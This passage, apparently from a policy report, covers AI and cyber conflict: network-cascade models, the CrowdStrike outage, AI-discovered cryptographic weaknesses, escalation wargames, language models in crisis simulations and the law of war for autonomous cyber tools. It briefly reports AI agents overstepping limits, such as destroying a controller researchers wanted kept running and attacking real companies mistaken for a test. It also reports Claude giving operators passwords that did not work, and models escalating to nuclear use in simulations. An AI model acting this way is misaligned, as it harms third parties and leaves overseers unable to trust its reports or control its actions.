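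The backlog then makes each machine easier to infect. Faghani gives a machine with B unrepaired flaws a susceptibility of 1 − e^(−ζB), where ζ (zeta) is a constant that he usually sets at 0.55. At that value, one unrepaired flaw gives a susceptibility of 0.42, and three give 0.81. He multiplies the strength of each link by the susceptibility, reduces the result further if there is a barrier, and computes L for the weighted links.

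His condition for a cascade has the same form as the standard threshold. An infection fades if κ/δ < 1/L, where κ (kappa) is the overall strength of spread and δ (delta) is the rate at which staff clean up or isolate compromised machines. A growing backlog can raise L, so a network that was below the threshold can cross it without anyone adding a link. But a large backlog may lead to only local damage if the barriers are good enough. The condition treats the backlog as fixed while the infection spreads, which is reasonable for a worm that takes hours but less so for an intruder who takes weeks.

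Faghani tested the model only on simulated data. Each run had 260 imaginary systems and lasted 70 time steps, with AI speeding up discovery by up to tenfold. He compared random networks with "small-world" ones, where a few shortcuts join distant parts, and "scale-free" ones, where a few hubs have very many links. Risk rose with faster discovery in all three types, and it was higher in the small-world and scale-free networks than in the random ones.

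In Faghani's results for networks with hubs, faster repair reduced risk more than segmentation did, which contradicts the claim in his abstract that segmentation can work better. Doubling repair capacity left a risk score of 0.657, compared with 0.828 for weakening the links by 60 percent and 0.623 for doing both. Faster repair probably did better because it cut the average backlog from about 0.88 flaws per machine to 0.33. By his formula, that makes machines less than half as susceptible to their neighbours, and it also leaves fewer flaws for attackers to use directly.

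The simulation does not really test the cascade condition either. The condition depends on how fast staff clean up compromised machines, but in Faghani's equations for the simulation, a machine's chance of being compromised can only rise. He describes the results as a check on how the model behaves and says the model needs data from real organisations. The paper gives a good argument for why backlogs and connections make each other worse, but no evidence of how much.

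### Attackers who choose and owners who disconnect

Both models assume that an attack spreads without choosing its targets. In the hub network, malware on an ordinary machine has only a one in seven chance of reaching the hub before staff clean that machine. A skilled intruder would look for the hub from the start, and an AI agent might too. The models therefore understate the danger from attackers who choose their targets.

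They also overstate it because owners can disconnect. Cutting a link lowers L or leaves it unchanged. But disconnecting causes disruption, as it did at the English hospitals that shut down email as a precaution even though WannaCry never infected them.

The owner also has to know where the links are. In a simple network, such as a single office with one connection to the internet, a technician can draw the layout and see what to cut. A large organisation has modems that people have forgotten about, contractors' logins and suppliers with their own links, so nobody can calculate its L with any confidence. This may be the best reason for the ICRC to single out complex systems. An army that wants to limit an attack's effects would have to predict how the attack will spread through an enemy network that even the enemy's staff may not fully understand.

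### The CrowdStrike outage

Many machines can also fail together without infecting one another. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers' Windows computers. Its program runs deep inside the operating system, where it is harder for malware to switch off, so the error crashed the whole computer. Many computers crashed again each time they restarted.

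CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, and about 37 times as many as WannaCry infected in its first seven hours. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some American emergency call centres lost service. Staff often had to repair each computer by hand, and Delta Air Lines took days to recover. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

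A faulty update crashed these computers without any attack. The epidemic threshold doesn't apply because the crashed computers didn't pass the fault to others. The damage depended on how many machines accepted the update at about the same time and on who owned them. Airlines and hospitals buy this kind of software because their computers are important.

An attacker who controlled such an update service could wipe the computers instead of crashing them. NotPetya's creators did this through an accounting program installed on far fewer computers.

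A supplier can reduce the risk by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty file to 1 percent of the roughly 8.5 million computers affected, about 85,000 would have crashed before anyone noticed. The company has since adopted staged releases. But security updates are often urgent, and customers who receive them last stay exposed to new attacks for longer.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes cascading failures across interconnected infrastructure as a systemic risk, which no single actor intends and for which many share responsibility. Nobody intended the CrowdStrike outage. The fault in the update was clearly CrowdStrike's, but the company shared responsibility for the outage with customers who had made thousands of separate, reasonable decisions to depend on the same supplier.

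### HAWK and the value of finding a flaw early

Computers depend even more widely on a small number of cryptographic methods, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Paoletto writes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that these methods protect everything from bank logins to a city's electrical grid. A flaw in the mathematics can do wider damage than a flaw in one company's program, because it affects everyone who uses the method, even if their programmers made no mistakes.

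HAWK was a new method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message or software update and whether anyone has altered it. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break much of today's cryptography. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard and had selected it as one of nine candidates for a third round of review. Cryptographers knew it needed more study, and Mattsson and Apon (2026), in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, had discussed a warning about its "relatively novel security assumptions".

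On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a better way to attack the cryptographic algorithm HAWK. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that the model halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. Cryptographers count strength in bits, and each bit doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

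A researcher posted the attack on HAWK to NIST's public mailing list. Another cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the algorithm about 17 hours after the post, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team's *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026). Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) notes that HAWK had survived two rounds of testing.

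The response was quick because nobody had to replace anything. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither the attack on HAWK nor another on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher, affects systems in use. If the attack on HAWK had been found a few years later, HAWK might already have been checking software updates on millions of machines.

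### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) then announced on 5 December that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected cryptographic methods or disclose how they found the weaknesses. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and say that NIST's newer standards, which rest on different mathematics, are not affected.

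The US government had issued its own warning three days earlier. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to the new standards faster. NIST (2026) then told all organisations to "aggressively accelerate" this move, starting with their most critical systems.

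*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, governments and the AI companies would be the first able to do it. Civilian hackers, who worry the ICRC in other areas, could not afford enough computing power unless someone published or stole a method that needed less of it.

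Replacing a cryptographic method takes longer than installing a patch because two computers can communicate only if both support the same method. A bank that adopts a new method must keep accepting the old one until every customer has switched, or lock out those who haven't. A pump controller may have the old method built into a chip. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years replacing the methods in their own systems, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A small water supplier has far fewer systems to change but must wait for its equipment makers to support the new method.

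Some of the harm may already be impossible to prevent. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. A new encryption method protects future messages but not those already copied.

The replacement also creates a new shared dependence, because several of the new standards use mathematical structures called lattices. On 30 November Anthropic published new results about lattices too. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, judges that the new attack on some lattices would need a quantum computer of "astronomical proportions", so the replacement need not wait. The attack is still a reason to build systems whose methods are easy to swap. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls this agility a better measure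 of readiness than faith in any one algorithm. NIST also has a signature standard without lattices that users can fall back on.

### How much to disclose

A flaw in a cryptographic method is harder to disclose privately than an ordinary flaw. No single company maintains the method, so it is hard to tell everyone who must replace it without also telling attackers. This mattered a great deal in December, but not with HAWK, because there was nothing to attack.

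In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues against the secrecy, saying that people without solid information are panicking. He also warns that a rushed replacement would cost more than a planned one and could knock important systems offline. The CrowdStrike outage supports his warning about systems going offline, since one hurried change to many machines can do as much damage as an attack. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) also found experts trying to calm readers of the government's warnings.

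Outsiders guessed at the missing details. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume that both main older families of methods, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that some elliptic curves were probably weak but that RSA might be adequate for a while. Neither guess has been confirmed. An organisation that follows Prince has much more to replace urgently than one that follows Valsorda.

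Keeping the method of attack secret for a while is easy to defend, because publishing it could help attackers immediately, while replacing the affected methods takes years. The case for hiding the names of those methods is weaker. Naming them would show attackers where to look, much as a patch does, but the NSA had already published a list of methods to remove, and foreign intelligence agencies can draw inferences from that list at least as well as Valsorda can.

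People also disagree about whether the research should continue. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it, partly because officials feared that China might steal the results, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The NSA is considering rules that include security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial AI users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because adversaries can make the same discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on that.

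Whether a pause would help depends on how likely others are to find the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI both found some within months, which suggests that rivals could too, but the companies have not said whether they found the same ones. They also have more computing power than almost anyone else. A pause might therefore gain some time, especially against theft. It would also leave the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, as one of the few organisations still looking. The NSA might keep a weakness to itself, as it did with EternalBlue.

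### When connection helps

The links that carry an attack can also carry the repair. In the hub example, a warning that halves the average repair time is enough to stop the infection, and the hub is the fastest way to send it. When a security company finds new malware on one customer's computer, it can protect all its other customers within minutes through the same kind of service that failed in July 2024.

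WannaCry's kill switch needed a connection too, so an infected machine with no route to the internet would still have lost its files.

Large suppliers can also speed up the switch to new cryptography. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare were among eight companies that backed the government's call, according to Paoletto. Between them they make the most popular browsers and phones and run much of the web, so their ordinary updates can change both ends of a great many connections without users doing anything. Isolated equipment can't be updated this way, so someone has to visit it.

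Whether a network connection does more good than harm depends largely on what it lets through. A pump controller can get most of the benefit by accepting only signed updates from its maker, since most of the risk comes from accepting connections from anyone who finds its modem. A more cautious utility can keep the pump offline and have a technician test each update in the office before carrying it to the site. Each fix then takes days longer, but an attacker on the internet has no direct way to reach the pump while it waits.

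## Wargames and the record on escalation

A cyberattack that cuts off water or power becomes an international crisis only if a government decides to respond. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, distinguish between conflict that worsens within cyberspace and conflict that spreads to bombs and missiles. Cyberattacks between states have become more frequent and more damaging since the 1980s, but they have not led to open war. Researchers disagree about whether that will remain true. AI is a new reason for concern because it could make attacks faster, more numerous and harder to control.

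### Five routes to a wider conflict

A government may mistake spying for preparation to attack, because spies and saboteurs break into networks in much the same way. In the earlier example of the missile depot, Sudland's generals made this mistake and bombed Norland's airfields. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) examines this danger in a crisis between the United States and China. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) warns that a nuclear-armed state could wrongly conclude that an enemy was attacking its nuclear forces.

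AI would let states run more intrusions, and an agent might do more than its operator wanted. In Axios' *The Big One*, Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, suggests that a state with hidden access to an enemy's water systems could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. Claude made a similar mistake on a small scale when it destroyed the controller that researchers wanted it to keep running. But Chinese hackers are known to have entered American infrastructure, and these intrusions have not started a war.

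An attacker may also feel pressure to use an exploit before a patch makes it worthless. This may have influenced the creators of WannaCry and NotPetya, who gave up little by using leaked exploits that were already losing their value. Nobody has measured whether AI increases or reduces this pressure overall. It could increase the pressure by helping defenders find the same flaws sooner, or reduce it by helping armies write replacement exploits quickly, so that they lose less by waiting.

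Damage can spread to a third country, which then has its own reasons to retaliate and may have allies who have promised to help. The main evidence, NotPetya, is fairly reassuring because the countries it reached responded with accusations, sanctions and criminal charges. Unlike the worms of 2017, an AI agent could be told to stay inside one country. But the models that attacked real companies during tests show that an agent may fail to identify where it is operating.

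Automated defences could act before people have decided what to do. Blocking an intruder is fairly harmless, but a defence that strikes back could hit the wrong computer. Suppose Sudland's defences automatically disable any server that attacks them, and Norland has routed its attack through a hospital in a neutral country. Sudland would then attack the hospital before any official knew about it. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, told Axios that he also worries about leaders who trust a machine's warning too much. There is no publicly known case of automated defences widening a conflict between states, so the evidence that they could comes mostly from wargames.

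Finally, a government may blame the wrong attacker, or see an attack where there was none. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes a supposed attack on a Florida water plant that turned out to be an employee's mistake. In 2026, Hugging Face did not know for days that an AI test had caused a break-in at the company. AI could make such errors more common, because attackers who use the same model may leave similar code behind, and a model can write misleading comments in any language. But AI could also help investigators compare evidence from many break-ins.

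Axios interviewed seven former officials and security experts, who tended to think that accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. Their backgrounds are relevant, but none of them can have much experience with AI-driven crises.

### A wargame about nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to test how people behave when they can hack an enemy's nuclear command system, or when the enemy can hack theirs. The game had 580 players in 115 teams. The researchers held one session online and the others at military colleges, universities and other institutions in several countries. About 71 percent of the players were American, and most were senior professionals. Around 15 percent described themselves as cyber experts and 16 percent as nuclear experts.

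Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, a neighbour of equal strength stirred up a revolt in a disputed region and took control of the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 actions. They had no live opponent and did not see the results of their choices.

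Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned teams to one of four situations. Some teams had an exploit that would probably stop the enemy from launching nuclear weapons, for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the enemy had such an exploit against them. Others had both the exploit and the vulnerability, or neither. The two descriptions used nearly identical words, so any difference in how confident players felt about them came mostly from the players.

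| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | 0% |

All the teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. The teams that had only a vulnerability never used them, and many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. Many theorists had instead expected fear to be the main danger, because a country that might lose control of its nuclear weapons would have a reason to fire them first.

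About 9 percent of plans in the second scenario included nuclear weapons, which is at most about ten teams. If half the teams had the exploit and it made no difference, the chance that all ten would be in that half is roughly one in a thousand, so the link between the exploit and nuclear use is probably real. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is much less reliable because it depends on only a few teams. The differences in nuclear alert are also much less reliable, since they amount to about seven teams.

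The exploit seems to have encouraged attacks by other means too. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote about trying to destroy or disable the enemy's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use the exploit alone, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to do it without hacking. More than 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit wrote one into their plans anyway, which is evidence of overconfidence.

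Some teams with a vulnerability also took the dangerous step of letting junior commanders launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or of automating the launch. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the enemy successfully attacked the command system, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. Under that order, an AI agent that entered the command system by mistake could start a nuclear war.

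The game also has a lesson for the ICRC about attacks on civilians. In the milder first scenario, 30 percent of teams included cyberattacks on civilian targets, although they mostly relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive moves. Many players considered hacking less provocative than other kinds of attack, which makes cyberattacks on civilians tempting for a government that wants to act without starting a war.

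The percentages are unreliable as forecasts, partly because Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one is likely to be. The players also risked nothing and faced no opponent who could respond. Such an opponent might have made them more careful or more aggressive. AI played no part in the game, but it could add to the overconfidence that the players showed. Claude, for example, has already given its operators passwords that did not work. If an AI agent mistakenly reports that the enemy's missiles are disabled, a minister may order an attack that relies on that report.

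In a later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider argues that a network's layout affects which danger is greatest. If a few hubs control everything, an attacker can be confident of disabling the enemy's forces and may be tempted to attack. If nuclear and conventional systems share a network, an attack on ordinary military communications can look like an attack on nuclear forces, or cause an accident. A separate network with many alternative paths is the safest design, but also the slowest and most expensive. She considers attacks that corrupt the data leaders rely on the most dangerous. The article presents a theory without testing it, though its point about hubs fits the way infections spread.

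### How the public judges cyberattacks

Leaders are more likely to retaliate if voters demand it. In a 2019 survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to an attack, to test whether people judge an attack by the weapon or by the harm. The experiment used nine versions of an attack on an American power plant, pairing each of three means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with each of three effects (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). The design appears in Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*.

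Americans were much more reluctant to escalate after a cyberattack than after a physical attack with the same effects. A cyberattack that killed people produced less support for air strikes than a bomb that killed the same number, so people were responding to more than the harm. Kreps and Schneider call this a firebreak, a gap that helps to stop a conflict in cyberspace from spreading to physical force.

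But the firebreak may not hold when a cyberattack kills people. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed news reports of terrorist attacks, some of them cyberattacks, to 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel. Of the cyberattacks, only the deadly ones produced strong support for military retaliation, mainly by making people angry. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a deadly cyberattack can make people very angry but still less angry than a bomb would.

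Hedgecock and Sukin argue in *Responding to Uncertainty*, based on their own survey experiment, that support for retaliation depends more on how surely and how soon a government identifies the attacker than on the type of weapon or the damage. The evidence is mixed, however. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes an experiment in which vivid reports of attacks on railways led people to demand military strikes even when the authorities were unsure who was responsible.

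AI could weaken the firebreak by making deadly attacks easier, or by helping investigators name an attacker while people are still angry, though both of these are guesses. The surveys also measure what people say about an imagined attack, and a president may ignore public opinion.

### Language models as the players

Since 2024, researchers have also had AI models play the leaders in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4. Each model controlled eight imaginary countries over 14 turns, and one of the three starting scenarios was a cyberattack. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. Those models are now obsolete, but the study led to many others.

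In 2025 Benjamin Jensen and colleagues published the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, which asked seven models for advice in 400 situations. Some models, such as Qwen2 72B, recommended escalation much more often than others, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to give more aggressive advice to the United States and Britain than to Russia or China. A government that asks an AI model for advice may therefore get a different answer if it changes supplier.

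For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put three newer models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. According to War on the Rocks, the models reflected on the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then acted, over many turns. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the 21 games.

This result is hard to compare with the 9 percent of human plans that included nuclear weapons, because Payne's models faced an opponent who could respond, while the human teams wrote a single plan for each scenario and never saw a reply. The gap may come from the design of the games as much as from the players. Models have also improved a great deal since his games, and newer ones may not make the same choices.

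These simulations mainly concern AI advice to leaders. The models in them choose between options such as talks, sanctions and invasion. A tool that finds software flaws makes no such choice, and a model that is reckless in an imaginary crisis may be careful when searching code, or the reverse. The simulations also leave out the human who hears the advice and can reject it. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* therefore calls for more games in which people make the decisions with AI help.

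The two uses of AI could still occur in the same crisis. If one AI agent reports an intrusion into the missile command and another advises the president on how to respond, the second would base its advice on any error in the first one's report. None of these simulations tests that combination.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to force

The record offers evidence of restraint. Healey and Jervis point out that no state had answered another state's cyberattack with armed force, even after attacks on power grids, banks and hospitals. They also cite a statistical study by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, in which rival states usually replied only to minor incidents, and in kind. The closest thing to an exception is probably Israel's bombing in May 2019 of a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. But Hamas is not a state, and the two sides were already exchanging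 fire.

Some cyber operations may have replaced violence. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled air strikes that might have killed about 150 people. He approved a cyberattack on Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently. Healey and Jervis call this effect a pressure release. But Trump had already decided that he did not want to kill so many people, so he might have held back even without a cyber option.

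That problem affects the whole record. Governments often choose hacking because they want to avoid a war, so it isn't surprising that war seldom follows. The record is weaker evidence of what would happen if a government used the same tools when it was willing to fight.

Erica and Shawn Lonergan attribute restraint to the weaknesses of cyber weapons. An army may not have a suitable one ready when a crisis starts. Its effects are uncertain and often limited, and using it shows the enemy which flaw to repair. In *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict*, they accept that escalation is more likely when a cyber operation affects a state's ability to fight, especially during a war. They base this on imagined scenarios because no such case has occurred. Erica Lonergan said in an Atlantic Council discussion that researchers have only recently begun to favour the view that cyber operations are not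 especially escalatory.

Healey and Jervis largely accept the evidence for restraint but think it depends on the political situation. In relatively peaceful times, hacking gives leaders a less dangerous option. In a severe crisis it may increase the danger, because cyber weapons work best by surprise, which gives each side a reason to strike early. Repeated crises could also make governments less willing to treat an attack as a minor provocation. Their theory fits the wargame, in which many more teams used the exploit once the enemy had invaded.

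### How governments answered the attacks of 2026

The attacks on American water suppliers partly tested these theories. The United States and Iran were already at war, so the question was whether hacking would make the war worse. The air strikes began before the known disruptions, which fits Healey and Jervis's argument that the threat of armed conflict can encourage more aggressive hacking.

President Trump at first played down Iran's role in the hack of a Minnesota water system, although US authorities considered Iran the likely attacker (Combs, *Trump blames 'incompetence', not Iran, for Minnesota water system hack*, 31 July 2026). Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, took the attacks on US water facilities as a warning from Iran, calling them "a shot across the bow" (OPB, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, 2026).

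CSIS suggests that Trump may have wanted to stop people from seeing the attacks as escalation, so that talks with Iran could continue. If so, the uncertainty about who was responsible helped to keep the peace. A simpler explanation is that Trump often criticises Minnesota's Democratic leaders and saw a chance to do it again. Both may be true, but a president could not play down an attack or use it to criticise political opponents if it had killed people and the culprit was obvious.

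Iran also used the threat of hacking to discourage further air strikes. Combs (2026) reported the warning on 11 August in *Iran warns of hacks and global internet cuts if US strikes resume*. According to Dawn, the Iranian-linked group Handala had called its break-in at a Californian water facility a "warning" and a reply to an American attack on Iran's water infrastructure. If the group really chose to leave the water running, a cyberattack took the place of a more violent reply, as the theory of restraint predicts.

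The United States then brought charges and imposed sanctions. According to Defense One's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (2026), on 24 August the Treasury sanctioned five Iranians over cyberattacks, and prosecutors had charged four of them the week before. The new sanctions list included nearly 60 people, companies and ships in all. The National Interest's *Iran's Cyber Retaliation Strategy* (2026) describes the sanctions as partly a response to the water sabotage.

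The sanctions are only loosely connected to the locked pumps. Greig (2026) reports in *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* that their wider aim was to pressure Iran while the United States tried to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The Treasury said the hackers worked for Iran's intelligence ministry, and the charges against four of them concerned email accounts at American agencies and the United Nations. American agencies link CyberAv3ngers to the Revolutionary Guard instead, so the government may not have punished the people who locked the pumps.

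Iran promised to retaliate for the sanctions, which were not the harshest available (Ghania and Lawder, 2026, *Iran vows to retaliate after US widens sanctions*). By December, CyberAv3ngers had begun a new campaign against water and energy companies. So the American measures did not end the attacks, though the attacks might have been worse without them. Britain did not publicly name the hackers who shut down one of its small power plants.

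These responses fit the theory of restraint, but they are a fairly easy test of it. The attacks caused no known deaths, and staff in Minnesota quickly switched to manual control and backup supplies. A government has little reason to respond with military force once a pump is working again, so good repairs may prevent escalation. The attacks also happened during a war with much larger causes, so even a new round of air strikes would have been hard to attribute to the hacking.

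### Whether slow operations predict fast ones

Almost all of the record comes from operations that people ran, usually over months. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone*, argue that cyberattacks have had little strategic effect because people can study only so many targets, write so many exploits and run so many campaigns at once. In 2022, for example, Russia attacked Ukraine's communications and energy networks at the start of its invasion, but the damage was limited and Ukraine recovered quickly.

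Bahrami and colleagues suggest comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery. If hackers disable five pumping stations a day and staff can restore eight, the disruption is temporary. If AI lets the hackers disable 20 a day, stations fail faster than staff can restore them, and a reversible attack starts to have the effect of a bombing campaign. The comparison is useful, although several members of the team work for companies that build or sell AI security tools.

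AI removes only some of the limits, however. A hacker still has to know how a pump can fail, and a cyber weapon may stop working when the target changes its equipment. The scholar Lennart Maschmeyer argues that attackers who gain speed tend to lose control or do less damage. The 2026 attacks mostly fit his argument. The PaperCut agents were very fast, but they had no reported physical effects. The July water attacks did have physical effects, and there is no known use of AI in them.

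More attacks would increase the risk of an armed response even if each one remained as safe as before. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that states had carried out 300 serious cyberattacks on each other without any armed response. Each attack could still have carried a small risk. If that risk were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no armed response in 300 attacks would be about 5 percent (0.99³⁰⁰). At that risk, ten attacks a year would lead to one armed response a decade on average, and 200 a year would lead to two every year. The real risk could be far lower, and many of the extra attacks would be too minor to matter, but the past record can't rule out such an increase.

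The effect of speed is harder to judge. *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports on a July 2025 meeting of about fifty experts. They thought attackers' use of AI had so far brought only gradual change, but that even brief periods of autonomy could create new problems of control, escalation and attribution. The first judgement is out of date, because attackers have since used AI agents to break into hundreds of organisations.

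A fast attack does not always require a fast decision. The PaperCut attacker could enter several organisations in seconds, but no government had to respond that quickly. After an attack on schools or even a water company, a government can spend weeks finding out who did it, and CSIS expects attribution to take at least that long. AI does not remove this delay, which lets tempers cool and gives diplomats time to talk.

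Waiting is much harder when the attack threatens the government's ability to respond. If Sudland believes that Norland's agents are disabling its missiles one by one, it may have only minutes to decide what to do. The record contains no such case, so it is a poor guide to one. It is probably still a good guide to ordinary attacks on civilian organisations, unless those attacks start killing people.

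Governments can therefore lower the risk by making sure they can wait before responding. Backup communications would let Sudland's leaders keep control of their missiles during an attack and find out who was responsible. They would also make an attacker less sure that an exploit will work, which is why Schneider and colleagues recommend them. In the wargame, the confident teams took the greatest risks.

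## The law of war applied to AI cyber tools

The law of war has no rules specific to cyber operations or AI, so its general rules on attacks have to cover both. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the law of war covers all weapons, including future ones. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

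### The rules and the states they bind

*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, explains the main rules on attacks. The last row below adds the rule on new weapons.

| Rule | Article | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 52 | Aim only at military objectives: objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose loss would give a definite military advantage |
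| No indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | Do not launch an attack that is not or cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, or whose effects you cannot limit |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) | Do not attack if the expected incidental harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage |
| Precautions | 57 | Check the target, choose the means that do least harm to civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful |
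| Legal review | 36 | Before adopting a new weapon, determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances |

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, so it does not bind any of the main parties to the 2026 war. India, Pakistan and Turkey have not joined either. The first four rules still bind all these states as customary law, which arises when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

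Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 is also customary law. The ICRC thinks every state must review its weapons either way, because every state must ensure respect for the law of war. The United States reviews its weapons under its own military policy.

Hospitals and water supplies have extra protection. According to the ICRC's *International humanitarian law and cyber operations during armed conflicts* (2019), armies must respect and protect medical services and must not disable objects that civilians need to survive, whatever kind of operation they use.

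### A supply network that shares software with hospitals

Suppose Norland wants to stop fuel and ammunition from reaching Sudland's front line. Sudland's army schedules deliveries with a commercial stock-control program, and Sudland's hospitals use the same program to order blood and medicine. Norland's cyber unit has an AI agent that can break into the servers running the program and wipe them, and nobody guides the agent once it starts.

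The army's servers are military objectives, but the hospitals' servers are not, even though they run identical software. A server that the program's maker runs for both kinds of customer is a harder case. Military use can make such a server a military objective, though the ICRC says that not every military use does. Even if the server is a military objective, Norland must still weigh the harm to the hospitals.

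Next, the commander has to decide whether the agent can be directed at military targets only. An order to wipe every server that runs the program would be indiscriminate, so the agent has to identify which servers belong to the army. Suppose there are 40 army servers and 160 hospital servers, and the agent classifies each one correctly 98 percent of the time. It would wipe about 39 army servers and 3 hospital servers.

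The Protocol sets no acceptable error rate, but Article 52 requires an attacker who is in doubt about an object civilians normally use to presume it is civilian. The agent should therefore spare any server it is unsure about, even if it misses some of the army's servers. Norland's staff could also check the agent's list of about 42 targets before it wipes anything. If that takes a day and the front is stable, the commander has no good excuse for skipping the check, especially since AI models have attacked real companies that they mistook for part of a test.

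The commander must also be able to limit the attack's effects. The agent might spread through the program's update service to customers in other countries. NotPetya would fail this test because its creators had no apparent way to contain it. The ICRC points out that malware spreads by itself only if someone builds in that ability. But an AI agent may find ways to spread that its makers never planned. Norland could restrict the agent to a fixed list of addresses and give it an expiry date and an off switch.

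Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site in about 2009, shows that such limits can work without AI. It infected many other computers, but it activated only where it found particular industrial software and had an expiry date in June 2012. But its creators knew a great deal about their target, and Norland may know much less.

The commander must count foreseeable harm even if it is indirect. The ICRC gives the example of intensive-care patients who die because a cyber operation cut the power to their hospital. In Norland's case, a hospital that can't order blood may run out in three days. The rule on precautions requires an attacker to find out what is feasible to find out, so the commander cannot avoid responsibility by not asking who else uses the program. The commander must compare this harm with the military advantage. A two-day halt in ammunition deliveries before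 a major offensive might justify some delayed hospital orders, but a few hours' delay to one convoy would not justify a dozen deaths.

If someone discovers during the attack that it is hitting hospitals, Norland must stop it. Stopping it in time is difficult when the agent can wipe all its targets in minutes, so either a person has to approve each group of targets, or the agent has to stop reliably when it finds signs of a hospital.

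### Who answers for a mistake

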